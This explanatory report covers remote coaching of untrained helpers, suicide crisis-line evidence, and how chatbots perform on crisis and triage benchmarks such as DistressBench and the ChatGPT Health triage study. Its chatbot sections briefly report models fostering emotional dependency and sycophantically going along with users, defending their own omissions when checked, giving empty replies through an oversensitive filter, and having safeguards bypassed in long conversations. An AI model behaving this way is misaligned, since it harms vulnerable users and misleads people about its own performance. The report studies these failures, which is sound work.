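People on a ship or an aircraft, or days from a road, may be many hours from an ambulance. A doctor then remotely directs whoever is there. At sea, this is usually an officer with some medical training. In the air, it is the cabin crew and perhaps a passenger who is a nurse or doctor. In the backcountry, it may be a companion with no training.

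Guiding a helper on a ship or airliner differs from handling a 911 call in three ways. Ships and airliners carry medical kits stocked from a standard list, so the doctor can name an item and be fairly confident that it is on board. The helper can take measurements, such as pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and write them down with the time. The doctor and helper can also agree when to talk next and which changes should prompt an earlier call.

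The gap between check-ins plus the time it takes to get help must be shorter than the time in which the patient could come to serious harm, because a problem that begins just after one check goes unnoticed until the next. If someone with a head injury could become critical within two hours, and a helicopter needs 90 minutes, the helper has to check at least every half hour. If the helicopter needs three hours, no schedule is frequent enough, so the doctor should request it now. The equivalent decision on an aircraft is whether to divert, and the captain makes it on the doctor's advice.

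Distance can also change the right instruction. Schultz reassures dispatchers that complications from a tourniquet usually take a few hours to develop, which is a good reason to apply one without hesitating when the patient is 15 minutes from a hospital. A sailor 12 hours from port could lose the leg even if the tourniquet saves their life, so the doctor needs to know exactly when it went on and may decide to replace it with packing and a pressure bandage. ILCOR's *FA 2025 COSTR Full Chapter* (2025) accordingly sorts first aid evidence by setting as well as by patient, helper and treatment.

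The experiments on remote support are small, and their results are mixed. Landgraf and colleagues (2019), cited by Hedberg and colleagues, found that first responders in simulated offshore emergencies took longer to act with telemedical support than without it. A delay that hardly matters for a fever could be fatal with a bleeding artery, so crews need to do the first minute's work from memory or a card and call afterwards. In *Evaluating the Effects of Situated and Embedded Visualisation in Augmented Reality Guidance* (Vickery, Brand and colleagues, 2025), 23 people with rusty or basic medical knowledge followed instructions in a headset, as an astronaut or sailor might when the link to a doctor is slow or broken. They worked more precisely when the instruction appeared on the object itself, such as the electrode they had to connect, than when it appeared nearby. Everyone had a headset,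 so the experiment does not show whether a headset is better than a paper checklist.

On a slow link, corrections also arrive after the helper has moved on, so the doctor has to send a short plan with branches ("if the pulse is over 120, do this") instead of one instruction at a time. With no link, an offline model like the one in *HandsOnAid* (2026) may contribute most safely by keeping the log and the schedule of checks, which a tired companion easily loses track of during the night.

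### Which tasks suit a remote coach

The number of steps seems to matter less than whether anyone can tell that a step has worked. Workers on the Swedish building sites did well when the nurse could see the blood, and the stadium volunteers failed at a task of about six steps, largely without knowing it. On this reasoning, pressing on a wound, giving naloxone and using a defibrillator are good tasks for an untrained person with a remote coach. A tourniquet is harder but worth attempting, because the patient may otherwise die within minutes. Pushing a jaw forward or packing a deep wound is unlikely to succeed when the coach can only give spoken instructions. The ratings in the table are rough judgements, and the step counts leave out the call for help.

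| Task | Steps | Can the coach see or hear success? | Can the helper undo a mistake? | Force or fine skill | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest compressions | 6 | Pace by ear, depth hardly at all | Broken ribs usually heal | Great force | Seconds count |
| Pressing on a wound | 2 | Yes, if the caller describes the blood or shows it | Yes | Steady force | 3 to 5 minutes if severe |
| Tourniquet | 6 | Bleeding stops, but tightness is hard to judge | Yes, within a few hours | Both | 3 to 5 minutes |
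| Back blows and thrusts | 2, repeated | Speech or coughing | Mostly, though thrusts can injure | Force | A few minutes |
| Naloxone spray | 3 | Breathing returns, after a delay | Little harm to undo | Neither | A few minutes |
| Adrenaline pen | 4 | Sometimes a click, then easier breathing | No, but the effect wears off | Some care | Minutes |
| AED | 4 | The device's voice | It withholds the shock if none is needed | Some care with the pads | Seconds count |
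| Birth | Few, mostly waiting | A cry | Not if pulling causes an injury | Gentle hands | Minutes to hours |
| Care at sea or in the backcountry | Dozens | Repeated measurements | Often, if a check catches it | Depends on the task | Hours to days |

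## What crisis lines show about coaching by conversation

Suicide crisis lines offer the best evidence on how much a trained person can do by talking, because researchers have listened to thousands of their calls. The counsellor can help only through conversation, with no physical procedure to coach. This evidence is useful even though the counsellor often never learns what the caller did after hanging up.

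The largest American service opened on 1 January 2005 as the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, a single number that routes callers to the nearest crisis centre. Joiner (2007) reported that the network had more than 120 centres. It now has over 200, and since 2022 anyone in the United States has been able to call or text 988, about themselves or somebody else.

### How a crisis contact runs

The counsellor begins by letting the caller say what has happened and showing that they understand. This can take several minutes, far longer than a dispatcher could spare, but a caller who doesn't trust the counsellor is unlikely to answer the next question honestly. If the caller has already done something to hurt themselves, the counsellor asks for their location first, as on any emergency line.

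Then the counsellor asks about suicide in plain words: "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" The wording matters as much as it does with the breathing question, because "You're not thinking of doing anything silly?" tends to lead the person to say no. Many people fear that a direct question will plant the idea, but research has not supported this.

If the answer is yes, the counsellor has to judge how soon the caller might act. Under the Lifeline's standards, which Joiner describes, counsellors consider the caller's desire to die, intent to act, capability, and whatever holds them back, such as a child or a friend in the next room. Someone can want to die for years without intending to do anything tonight. According to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Background Paper NSPL Risk Assessment Standards* (2016), centres began phasing in the standards in January 2007 and were expected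 to follow them by that September.

For a caller who is not about to act, the conversation mainly produces a safety plan. The plan lists, briefly and in the caller's own words, signs that a crisis is building, things that help when the caller is alone, people and places that distract them, people they can ask for help, and professional numbers. It also includes ways to put distance between the caller and anything they might use to hurt themselves. A safety plan is a cognitive aid that the user helps to write. The counsellor can test it by asking what the caller will do first after hanging up and what might get in the way.

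Many centres also ring back a day or so later if the caller agrees. This is worth doing because, as *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) found, only about half of the suicidal and crisis callers referred to mental health care went on to use it. Lack of health insurance and their own beliefs about mental health problems stopped some of them.

### The friend who wants to know what to do

A caller in crisis is both the patient and the helper. A friend or relative who calls about someone else is much more like a bystander at a cardiac arrest. They are untrained and frightened for someone they love, and they have to carry out whatever the coach suggests.

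*Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (2022) draws on reports from 30 counsellors at six centres about 172 such calls. Most callers were worried about a relative or friend. The study covered only calls about people the counsellors judged to be at imminent risk, so it provides little evidence about callers who are merely uneasy about someone.

Suppose a woman calls because her brother has told her that everyone would be better off without him. The counsellor finds out where he is and whether anyone is with him, then gives her one task at a time. She rings him and asks whether he is thinking about killing himself. If he says yes, she listens without arguing and finds out whether he has a plan. The next instruction depends on what she reports, so this is the same coaching cycle at a slower pace. It has the same weakness as an emergency call, because the counsellor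 works from a second-hand description. If the brother says no, he may be telling the truth or he may just want to end the conversation.

The sister can also do things the counsellor can't, such as sit with him, move dangerous things out of the house, take him to hospital, or ask a neighbour to go round. A coach who just comforts her and gives her a number to pass on misses the chance to help her do these things.

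Tests of chatbots have mostly ignored the friend who calls about someone else, because their simulated users are the people at risk. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark built with more than 80 mental health experts, says that people use AI to support someone they care about, among other things, and that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies. A friend's call about an emergency does not fit neatly into either a test of emergencies or a test of supporting someone else.

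### What researchers heard on real calls

For *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007), Mishara and colleagues monitored 2,611 calls to 14 centres in the 1-800-SUICIDE network, a forerunner of the Lifeline. They drew models of good practice from the literature and surveys of crisis centres, then rated what the helpers did. Two models described the help callers received. In active listening, the helper mainly reflects back what the caller says and feels. In collaborative problem-solving, the helper and caller work out what the caller can do next. Centres differed greatly in the kind and quality of help they gave.

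Later monitoring in California found similar unevenness. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* reports on 241 calls that evaluators rated during visits to ten hotlines. Most responders established good rapport, and nearly half of the callers were less distressed by the end. But hotlines varied considerably in how often responders asked about current risk, earlier suicidal thoughts and past attempts, as their guidelines required. The share of callers at risk of suicide also differed widely, with 3 percent at one hotline and 57 percent at another.

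The best-known evidence that calls help comes from a pair of studies at eight American centres in 2003 and 2004. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers and found that their suicidality fell significantly between the beginning and end of the call. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007) followed 1,617 callers who were in crisis but not suicidal, and found that their hopelessness fell during the call and kept falling over the following weeks. According to SAMHSA, the federal agency that funds the line, 14 percent of the suicidal callers said without prompting that the call had saved their life.

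These results are encouraging, but neither study had a comparison group. People tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have felt better an hour later anyway. Only 35 percent of the suicidal callers took part in the follow-up, and those who were doing badly may have been the hardest to reach. At the time of RAND's report, no study had shown that hotlines lower suicide rates. Suicide is so rare that a study would need an enormous number of callers to detect such an effect, if there is one.

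Evaluations of the newer service face the same difficulty. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) reports that demand and public funding have both grown since 988 opened, and treats callers' opinions of their care as one measure of effectiveness. Those opinions matter because a caller who felt dismissed may never call again, but they cannot show what would have happened without the call.

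### Scripts and trained judgement

An emergency dispatcher can read most of a CPR call from a card, but crisis lines train the people who answer calls and then let them choose their own words. One randomised trial shows what such training changes.

Madelyn Gould of Columbia University and colleagues tested a workshop called ASIST (Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training), which teaches people to talk with someone who is suicidal. They randomly assigned 17 Lifeline centres to start the programme in one of three periods, so that centres still waiting could be used for comparison. At each centre, some staff learned to teach the workshop and then trained their colleagues. The study used 1,507 monitored calls from 1,410 suicidal people in 2008 and 2009, according to the abstract reproduced in ASIST Network's *Impact of ASIST on NSPL*.

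By the end of the call, callers who spoke to an ASIST-trained counsellor were significantly more likely to feel less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful than callers who spoke to other counsellors. Yet the training had changed few of the counsellor behaviours that the researchers measured. The callers' improvement was linked to some of the skills ASIST teaches, including exploring reasons for living and finding friends or relatives who could help. SPRC's *ASIST’s Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* reports that trained counsellors were no more likely to show empathy or establish rapport. They were also no more thorough in asking about past suicide attempts or current plans, and counsellors in both groups too often failed to ask about them.

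Callers did better although little else changed, which is puzzling. A few specific moves may matter a great deal, or the raters may not have been able to capture timing and tone. The improvement could also be due to chance, because the trial randomised only 17 centres, however many calls each one took.

The missing risk questions are easier to interpret. Counsellors should ask nearly every suicidal caller these questions but can forget to when absorbed in a difficult conversation, so the questions are well suited to an on-screen checklist. A checklist is poorly suited to exploring someone's reasons for living, because the counsellor has to respond to what the caller has just said. A crisis line therefore seems to need both a script of what to find out and trained judgement about how to ask. An AI system could plausibly provide both, with ordinary software tracking which questions remain and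 a language model choosing when to ask them. This would have to be tested, since a model can ask every question on the list and still sound mechanical.

### Sending help without consent

Under the Lifeline policy discussed in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016), counsellors who believe a caller is about to die first try to get the caller to cooperate in staying safe, for example by agreeing to have a friend come over. If the caller will not or cannot cooperate, the centre can send emergency services anyway.

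The policy grew out of the evaluations published in 2007, which found that centres handled such calls very differently. Across eight centres, counsellors started an emergency rescue in 37.9 percent of cases where the caller had acted to kill themselves immediately before ringing. This figure is old and covers a small, extreme group. It counts all rescues, whether or not the caller agreed, so rescues against the caller's wishes were presumably fewer. The share of all contacts that led to such a rescue must be lower still, since many callers are in no immediate danger.

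The case for intervening is that suicidal crises often pass and a person who calls a crisis line usually has some wish to live. A counsellor who respects a refusal during the crisis may be following a choice the caller would have reversed the next day. Doctors accept a similar duty. Ateev Mehrotra of Brown University, quoted in The Standard, describes a responsibility to act when someone seems to be at high risk of suicide.

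Critics object that sending responders without a caller's consent harms some of the people it is meant to protect and keeps others from calling. A visit may involve armed police and lead to a forced hospital stay and a bill. Someone who has been through that, or has a friend who has, may decide never to be honest with a counsellor again. For this reason, some peer-run lines promise not to send anyone without consent.

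Whether forced visits save lives overall depends heavily on how many people they deter from calling. Suppose that a forced visit prevents a death in one case out of 20, and that an ordinary call prevents one in 1,000. If each forced visit deterred 50 people from calling, that would cancel the benefit, even before counting the harm to the person visited. These numbers are invented for illustration, and the deterrent effect is the hardest of the three to measure because people who decide not to call leave no record. The argument supports a high threshold for forced visits and openness about the policy more clearly than it supports abolishing them. The case for sending help is much stronger when a caller has already taken potentially fatal action than when a caller will not promise to be safe.

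### The 35 percent figure

People in crisis also talk to chatbots. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intent or plans in conversations with ChatGPT.

In October 2026, TIME reported on new research in which chatbots spotted distress well but often failed to refer users to resources (Nix 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). The research is almost certainly *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues 2026), from the company Scale AI. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model fully recognised a crisis, it then failed on resources. This does not mean that one in three chatbot conversations ended with no mention of a crisis line.

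The benchmark has 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side, and each conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 criteria, such as whether the reply mentions a particular service. Rein and colleagues ran 25 models three times each and had three language models grade the replies by majority vote. These judges agreed with clinicians somewhat better than the clinicians agreed with one another.

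A conversation counted towards the 35.3 percent if the reply missed even one of the criteria on resources. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these failures and found that the model had offered some route to human help in 94.5 percent and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77 percent. The 5.5 percent that offered no route amount to about 2 percent of all conversations in which the model recognised the crisis. The replies usually failed because their advice was incomplete or generic.

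The scores on each part of the task are more informative. The best score in each row can come from a different model.

| What the rubrics asked for | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Not moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Resources the person can use | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
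| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The disclaimer scores in the bottom row deserve little weight, because the template required every rubric to include a disclaimer criterion and clinicians barely agreed on when a reply had met it. The gap in de-escalation, meaning steps that help the person become calmer and safer, is more serious. Several models were compassionate more than 85 percent of the time but de-escalated less than half the time. Overall scores also barely rose as the danger became more pressing, from 70.0 percent with users who were planning to harm themselves to 71.9 percent with users who were acting on those plans.

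### Noticing, asking, referring and staying

A chatbot can notice that someone is in danger, ask about it, refer the person to help, and stay in the conversation. A chatbot that scores well on one of these may not score well on another.

Current models detect open statements of suicidal intent fairly reliably, but indirect ones less so. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on role-plays of 10 to 15 turns that 50 clinicians designed for the company Mpathic. Six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers, but had trouble when the signs were subtle or built up slowly. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions and found in August 2026 that recent models almost never encouraged suicide and connected users with human support more often than older models had. But the recent models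 still tended to treat requests for creative writing about suicide as ordinary writing tasks and help with them, even when the details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. A few also helped with farewell notes.

It is harder to judge how much danger someone is in than to notice the danger. In late 2024, Ryan McBain of RAND and colleagues asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that none of the chatbots directly answered a question at the highest level, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. At the three levels in between, the level of risk made no significant difference to whether a chatbot answered. Those models are now out of date, but the experiment is still a useful warning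 against testing only the obvious cases.

Asking directly about suicide is the step chatbots seem most likely to skip. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care. Each received the same series of messages, which escalated from passive suicidal thoughts to a stated plan. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a summary from a company that makes a wellbeing app, reports that only five ever asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Human counsellors also leave out risk questions, but the omission is more surprising in software, which could have a built-in reminder.

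Unlike DistressBench, VERA-MH separately scores whether a chatbot asks about risk. One language model plays users based on 100 personas, some at high risk and some at none, and another answers up to 35 mostly yes-or-no questions about how the chatbot behaved. Two of the test's five dimensions are detecting possible risk and confirming it with clarifying questions. A chatbot that detects risk but never asks about it has to treat a passing remark and a suicide plan for tonight the same way. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which compared VERA-MH's ratings with clinicians', also counts false alarms against a chatbot.

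Most chatbots refer people in crisis to help, but the details they give are often wrong. In the study of 29 chatbots, 23 offered an emergency number, but only five initially gave one that was correct for the user's location. Most responded as if the user were American. Moen notes that in the RAND experiment, ChatGPT kept giving the number that 988 had replaced, much as a model may give outdated steps for helping someone who is choking. ChatGPT Health has also shown its crisis banner inconsistently. Some US states now require chatbots to have a crisis protocol.

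There is less evidence on staying in the conversation. In Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, a 2025 comparison of six models, only two consistently invited the user to keep talking. One model in DistressBench returned no text in 34.2 percent of conversations that followed an escalating pattern but in only 0.8 percent of those about planning a suicide, apparently because its safety filter reacted to agitation. A test that checks only for harmful content would pass these empty responses.

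Longer conversations bring other problems. A 2026 study summarised by Moen took three chatbots through suicide scenarios that worsened over seven simulated days, with nine runs per chatbot. On the last and most dangerous day, ChatGPT referred the user to human help in all nine runs, DeepSeek in four, and the companion app Replika in one. Attempts to bypass the safeguards through conversation succeeded in 21 of the 27 runs. With so few runs, the differences between products are uncertain, but the safeguards were clearly unreliable when challenged.

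### Refer at once or keep talking

The simplest rule for developers is to have the model give the crisis number and stop. This limits what the model can get wrong and refers the person to somebody who can assess the danger and send help. Long conversations can also make people dependent on the model. Rein and colleagues collected 20 adversarial conversations with one model, each about 40 exchanges long, and 18 contained a violation. Most often the model went along with the user to keep rapport, and in ten conversations it fostered emotional dependency.

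But a referral helps only if the person follows it. About half of the Lifeline callers given a referral did not, even though they had just spoken to a trained counsellor. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that a chatbot that withdraws as soon as someone mentions suicide can leave them feeling dismissed or abandoned and discourage them from seeking help elsewhere. Some of these people may have told nobody else. Mehrotra also rejects a blanket refusal to answer anything that contains the word "suicide".

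DistressBench cannot settle this, partly because its judges graded only the model's last reply. In 21 percent of the sampled multi-turn failures, the model had given a route to help earlier and did not repeat it. Clinicians may well want it repeated, since people in distress miss things, but a model that has already given it and is now talking someone through the next hour has hardly failed to refer them to help. When Rein and colleagues asked models to compare their own replies with ones that met the missed criteria, the models usually chose their own. For missing resources, 39.4 percent of their written reasons explicitly defended the omission. Some of that may be rationalisation, and some may be real disagreement about what good support looks like. Rein and colleagues leave that question to clinicians.

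On present evidence, the best policy is for a chatbot to refer people to a crisis line early and keep talking with them until a human takes over. It can ask directly about suicide, give the correct local number in the same short reply, and offer to keep talking while the person calls or texts. It should repeat the number when the danger rises or when the person is about to leave. If the person has already acted on suicidal thoughts, calling an ambulance comes before any other topic. This policy does not justify a chatbot becoming someone's only confidant for weeks, the situation in which tests find the worst failures. No trial has compared it with immediate referral alone. Such a trial should measure whether people reach a human rather than how well the transcripts score.

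### What carries over to physical first aid

Some habits of crisis counsellors transfer directly to emergency coaching. They ask the important question in words that are hard to misunderstand, as a dispatcher should when asking about breathing. They look for other people who can help, which was associated with better results for callers in the ASIST trial. Asking "Who else is there?" is just as useful when a patient needs moving. They also stay on the line until someone else takes over.

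Emergency dispatchers can't work at the pace of a crisis line. Five minutes spent building trust may be the most useful part of a crisis call, but during a cardiac arrest the same delay would take away much of the patient's chance of survival. Dispatchers still have to deal with the caller's fear, and the quickest way is usually to give the caller something to do. One sentence of reassurance is enough if an instruction follows it.

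Crisis counsellors and emergency call-takers also need to make requests in nearly opposite ways. A safety plan works only if the caller means to use it, so the counsellor asks, offers and negotiates. In the Australian emergency calls described earlier, telling callers they were going to do CPR worked far better than asking whether they wanted to. Training a model to be good at supportive conversation could therefore make it worse at coaching CPR. It could also make the model's replies too long. Longer replies scored higher in DistressBench, and the model with the longest replies had a median of 747 words, which would take about five minutes to read aloud.

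Crisis tests expose one failure that a first aid coach could easily share. A model can recognise the emergency and respond kindly and accurately, but leave out the step that would help. "That sounds terrifying, and you're doing the right thing by reaching out" is unobjectionable, but it doesn't tell a caller where to put their hands.

Occasionally one call needs both skills, as when a friend finds someone who has just tried to kill themselves. The coach deals first with the ambulance, the breathing, and any bleeding. If the person is awake, the friend should stay with them and talk calmly, and the coach can suggest what to say. Asking why they did it can wait until the crew has arrived.

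## Calling in professional help and handing over

A coach can bring in professional help by telling the layperson to call, placing the call itself, or connecting a dispatcher while coaching continues. If no professional can be reached, the coach has to continue without one.

| Situation | What the coach does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has a free hand and a working phone | Tells that person to call now and to say when it is ringing | Everyone assumes someone else has called |
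| The only helper cannot stop, or the patient is alone and has gone silent | Places the call and says so aloud | A false alarm, or the wrong location |
| A call-taker has answered, but the layperson still needs instructions | Keeps coaching until a dispatcher takes the lead | Two voices give different instructions |
| There is no signal, or help is hours away | Goes on alone and keeps trying to reach someone | The coach just repeats "call an ambulance" |

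The AI should escalate based on signs the layperson can report, without waiting for a diagnosis. Someone who doesn't respond, can't speak for lack of breath, or is bleeding through firm pressure needs an ambulance whatever the cause. So does someone who keeps getting worse despite the usual treatment, which is easier to miss because no single moment looks dramatic.

If software places the call, it should ring the emergency number and put the layperson on the line instead of relaying a message. Brune, Haut and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of dispatching after motor vehicle accidents*, studied 1,546 crashes in Essen, Germany, including 111 in which the car had alerted a private service centre that then phoned the dispatchers. Dispatchers took 2 minutes 41 seconds to send an ambulance after relayed alerts and 1 minute 39 seconds after other calls. They also had to send extra units later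 in 23 percent of the relayed cases and 9 percent of the others. The crashes may have differed in other ways, but the relayed alerts came in on a non-priority line, and dispatchers often had to work from a second-hand account.

### The ChatGPT Health study

None of these options helps if the coach doesn't realise that the patient needs a professional. The best-known test of that judgement is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026), which examined OpenAI's new consumer tool.

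The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, making 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each vignette under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as lack of insurance. Three of the study's physicians had set the correct level of urgency beforehand. The table shows results for the half of the vignettes that had a single correct level.

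| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 percent of emergencies attracted most of the attention. In all of those cases, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But the 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios. In one, a 36-year-old with asthma was still wheezing after using a rescue inhaler four times, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of 32 responses. In the other, it under-triaged a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin, in 5 of 32.

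In the asthma case, the tool's response mentioned slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. When the researchers separately tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the tool sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original emergencies lowers the share missed from 52 percent to 17 percent (33 of 192). Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because the researchers chose the cases instead of sampling them from real use.

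In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said the tool handled textbook emergencies but had trouble where there was an "element of time". For example, asthma that is not responding to an inhaler is dangerous mainly because it may worsen over the next few hours.

The 65 percent figure makes the over-triage sound worse than it was. Most of these patients were told to book an appointment when they could have stayed at home, and none were told to go to an emergency department.

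The context sometimes changed the advice. In cases where two levels of urgency were acceptable, the share of responses that shifted rose from 3.3 to 13.3 percent when a friend or relative commented. Thirty of the 32 shifted responses were still acceptable, and these comments had no significant effect in the clear cases. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out meaningful effects.

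Measurements helped most with minor illness. ChatGPT Health over-triaged non-urgent cases in 95 percent of responses without them and 34 percent with them. They did not help with emergencies. All five responses that missed ketoacidosis came from the version with laboratory results, and the tool called some of those results reassuring. This matters more now that OpenAI has announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, 2026).

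### An erratic crisis banner

ChatGPT Health could also show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, again with two versions of each and 16 conditions. The banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 vignettes. One scenario involved a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms, and in none when it also included normal laboratory results, which don't show whether someone is about to take an overdose.

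The researchers call the pattern inverted because the banner appeared more reliably when the patient had not thought of a method. The counts in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) support this only weakly. Among responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 where the patient had a method and 23 of 96 where the patient did not. All 23 came from a single scenario. "Erratic" is a safer description. That is still a problem, because a link to a crisis line is one of the easiest forms of escalation to automate.

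### OpenAI's reply and the tests of newer models

OpenAI welcomed the research but said it did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to an NBC News report reposted by Word & Brown as *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* (2026). The tool is designed to allow follow-up questions, whereas the study scored one answer to one message.

The objection has some force. The study prompted ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. An AI could not coach someone under those instructions. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, so the tool is unlikely to do better with them. Both points are plausible, and a single-message test cannot show which matters more.

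In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the study's 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied how the question was worded and how the model had to answer. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes.

| Message | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
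|---|---|---|
| The study's exact prompt | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| The same facts in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| The same facts in a patient's words | One letter only | 21% |

Letting the models answer freely made them look worse, and the answers themselves explain much of the difference. For the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, a typical answer told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale had no level for "today", so the judges scored this as 24 to 48 hours. In another set of cases, which language models had written under a physician's direction, answering freely made the models look better. For an asthma attack, one model never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 tries, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times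 when answering in its own words. The researchers had argued in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation rescues the models' performance, but they now say the fuller test does not support this.

They also question the standard. Their physician reviewer did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. One reviewer does not outweigh three, but asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses, so much of the 52 percent depends on a disputed judgement.

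Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and apparently nobody has repeated the study on it since. The original data show one miss on the basic versions of the four emergency vignettes, too few to compare with the newer models' 17 percent.

Other tests of newer systems suggest improvement but still find misses:

- Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, ran the same vignettes on a tool built for physicians. It under-triaged 12.5 percent of the emergencies, all of them in versions without measurements.
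- *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8 percent of its high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 percent and Grok 4.1 22 percent.
- Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that chatbots missed 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5 percent), and that 97 percent of all their errors were towards more urgency.

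OpenAI also says the free default version of ChatGPT now performs about as well as its frontier models on the company's health tests (Southern, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, June 2026).

The psychiatric misses resemble the asthma ones. The chatbots often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly but advised getting care within 24 to 48 hours because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. They reported high confidence in all 23 misses, so a rule that escalates only when the model is unsure would have caught none of them. A better rule would escalate based on warning signs, such as a rescue inhaler that has stopped working.

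A conditional answer like the one about ketones can be good coaching if the coach waits for the reading. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60 percent of the free-text answers made escalation depend on information the model did not have. In an ordinary chat, the user may read such an answer, find no test strips and go to bed. A coach should ask for the result now, set a time limit, and treat silence or "I can't find the meter" as a reason to call for help. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest testing models on conversations with scripted replies, which would show whether a model follows up.

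### How many needless calls each emergency brings

A coach that called an ambulance for everybody would miss no emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overestimate urgency more often. They also found that the chatbots ranked cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in where they set the cut-offs. Developers can therefore choose, to some extent, which errors a chatbot is more likely to make.

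Suppose that a share p of conversations are emergencies. The coach triggers a call in a share s of those, and in a share f of the rest. The number of needless calls for each emergency caught is

f × (1 − p) / (s × p)

The outcomes below are for 10,000 conversations with a coach that catches 95 percent of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of other cases.

| Share that are emergencies | Emergencies caught | Needless calls | Needless calls per emergency caught |
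|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 500 | 53 |

The coach is equally accurate in every row. It would do well on a line that people call only when something is badly wrong, but the same software could overwhelm dispatchers if it answered every health question asked on a phone. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT Health's reported 40 million daily users made a needless emergency call, that would be 40,000 calls a day, spread over many countries.

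The average also doesn't show how many needless calls extra caution adds for each additional emergency caught. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations are emergencies, and that a less cautious version of the coach catches 90 percent of them with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. It catches 90 emergencies and makes 198 needless calls. Raising the catch rate to 95 percent and the false-alarm rate to 5 percent catches five more emergencies but adds 297 needless calls, about 59 for each additional emergency.

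The needless calls may still be worth making. If one in 20 missed emergencies ends in a death, each life saved takes about 1,200 needless calls. At two minutes each, those calls use 40 hours of dispatchers' time, which is not much for a life. If each call sends an ambulance out for an hour, they use 1,200 hours of crew time, and somebody else may die waiting. The coach can therefore have a fairly low threshold for connecting a caller to a dispatcher, as long as the dispatcher can sort the calls before sending anyone.

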